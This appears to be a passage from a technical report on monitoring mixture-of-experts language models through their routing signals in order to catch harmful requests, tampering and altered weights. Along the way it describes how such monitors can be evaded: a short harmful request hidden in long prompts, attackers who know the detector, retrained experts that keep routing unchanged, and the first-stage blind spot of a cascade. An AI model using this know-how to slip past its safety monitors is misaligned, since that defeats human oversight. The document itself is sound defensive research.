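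The same tests found a weakness that routing monitors may share. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones, where the harmful request was a small part of the text. RouteScan's load shares are also averages over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a long document could be missed for the same reason. The detector from Yang and colleagues avoids averaging by reading only the last token, but it relies on attention to carry the relevant information to that token.

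False-alarm rates can also be lower in practice than in testing. At one threshold, the detector from Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their main test but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. The 5.5% rate that Yang and colleagues measured could therefore be too high or too low for a particular service.

All of these production results concern hidden states, so they are better evidence for cascades in general than for routing signals. Reflection AI chose hidden states even though the full name of its model, Beam-501B-A23B, suggests an MoE model that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token.

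### Requests, answers and tampering

A monitor could look for a harmful request, a harmful answer, tampering with the running model, or altered weights. The table shows what each kind of routing signal could reveal. Direct evidence supports only the entries marked "tested".

| Target | Router logits at the end of the prompt | Expert totals for the prompt | Experts chosen during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
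| Harmful request | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | Possibly, but only once the answer has begun |
| Harmful answer | No | No | Possibly |
| Tampered running model | Some changes to hidden states or routing | Silenced or forced experts | Silenced or forced experts |
| Altered weights | Changes that affect routing | Larger changes in routing | Larger changes in routing |

Signals from the prompt cannot show whether the model complied, so a monitor that relies on them may flag a request the model refused or miss one that led to a harmful answer. Anthropic checks the prompt and the answer together partly because some disguised requests become recognisable only after the model starts to respond. Replacing separate checks with a joint one roughly halved the number of serious vulnerabilities testers found per attempt, although this compares only 13 vulnerabilities with 2.

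Harmful answers also seem harder to detect than harmful requests. At a strict threshold, the detector from Alfano and colleagues caught 71% of harmful requests and 62% of harmful passages in the model's output.

Routing during the reply might separate refusals from harmful answers. InnerExpert tracks routing during the reply, but only to find false statements. An operator who can read the reply may have little reason to infer from routing whether the model complied. Routing would be more useful to an outside auditor who must not see the text, but token-level routing records reveal much of that text anyway.

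Tampering with the running model can leave an obvious trace in its routing. An expert that normally processes 6% of tokens should handle about 6,000 of the next 100,000, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that someone had silenced it. An expert that suddenly processes every token would be just as suspicious. But an attacker who controls the server may be able to falsify the records. A routing monitor can also miss changes inside the experts. One of the attacks described earlier reduced refusals while leaving the routing almost unchanged.

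To look for altered weights, an auditor could run a fixed set of prompts and compare the model's routing with that of a trusted copy. A large difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. A close match would not prove that the weights were intact, since an attacker can retrain experts while largely preserving the routes to them. Anyone with access to the weight files can check them more reliably by comparing their cryptographic checksum with that of the original files. Routing comparisons would be useful mainly when the auditor cannot inspect the files but can trust the routing records.

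### Attackers who know about the monitor

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that detectors built on internal representations have failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Nobody appears to have tested a routing monitor against such attackers. Yang and colleagues tested their monitor on existing benchmarks, and Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan on jailbreaks written without knowledge of it.

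There is little reason to expect router outputs to be safer from attack than other internal signals, since they come from the same hidden states. Keeping the detector's weights secret could make an attack harder but would not necessarily make the detector robust.

The production studies show that routing monitors still need much more work. In about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's final system, human testers found one serious vulnerability but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is much stronger evidence than a score on fixed prompts, but it applies to the whole cascade, not to the probe alone. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, their detector cut the rate of undetected successes from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking system had received no feedback from the detector, so this result does not show how well the detector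 would withstand attacks that adapt to it.

A cascade makes the first stage an attractive target, because the second classifier never checks a request that the first one clears. Sending the second classifier a random sample of cleared requests would find few misses. In the earlier example, about 944,000 requests pass without an alarm and 40 of them are harmful, so a random check of 10,000 would find fewer than one on average. Deliberate attacks by testers are therefore a better way to find what the monitor misses.

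### Keeping a detector up to date

Each router-logit detector is built for one model. The versions for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL take different numbers of router scores, so neither can run on the other model. Retraining a model may also change an expert's role, even if the number of experts stays the same. Lv and colleagues calibrate RouteScan separately for each deployment profile, and Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their detector would transfer to other deployed systems.

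Fine-tuning is a particular concern because it can change routing. The SafeMoE experiments measured routing drift at the last token of harmful instructions, close to where Yang and colleagues read the logits. The drift was larger after training on harmful examples, so a detector might become less reliable just as the model stops refusing. It might also keep working, because routing can change considerably without removing the differences that the detector uses. The published tests of the two routing detectors keep each model's weights fixed, so an operator would have to measure this.

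Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, should usually cause smaller changes. But even a small change can alter which experts are chosen. Suppose the two candidates for the last place have logits of 1.00 and 0.98, and rounding lowers the first by 0.03. The second expert now processes the token. For a detector that uses logits, one input changes by 0.03, while for one that uses expert totals, a whole token moves from one expert to another. Many such changes may cancel out over a long prompt, but less so over a short one. Models such as gpt-oss, whose chosen experts have nearly equal weights, may be especially sensitive.

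Gao treats the loss of monitor accuracy after model updates as a separate problem from choosing a threshold. An operator can check for both by rerunning a fixed set of labelled prompts after every change to the model, its precision or its standard instructions. If the detector still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones but the scores have shifted, a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking has worsened, the detector needs retraining. Yang and colleagues used 5,200 labelled examples to train their detector, and fitting a linear classifier to that many takes little computation. Setting a new threshold may need more work, because guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 recent requests from the service's own users, and someone has to confirm that they are harmless.
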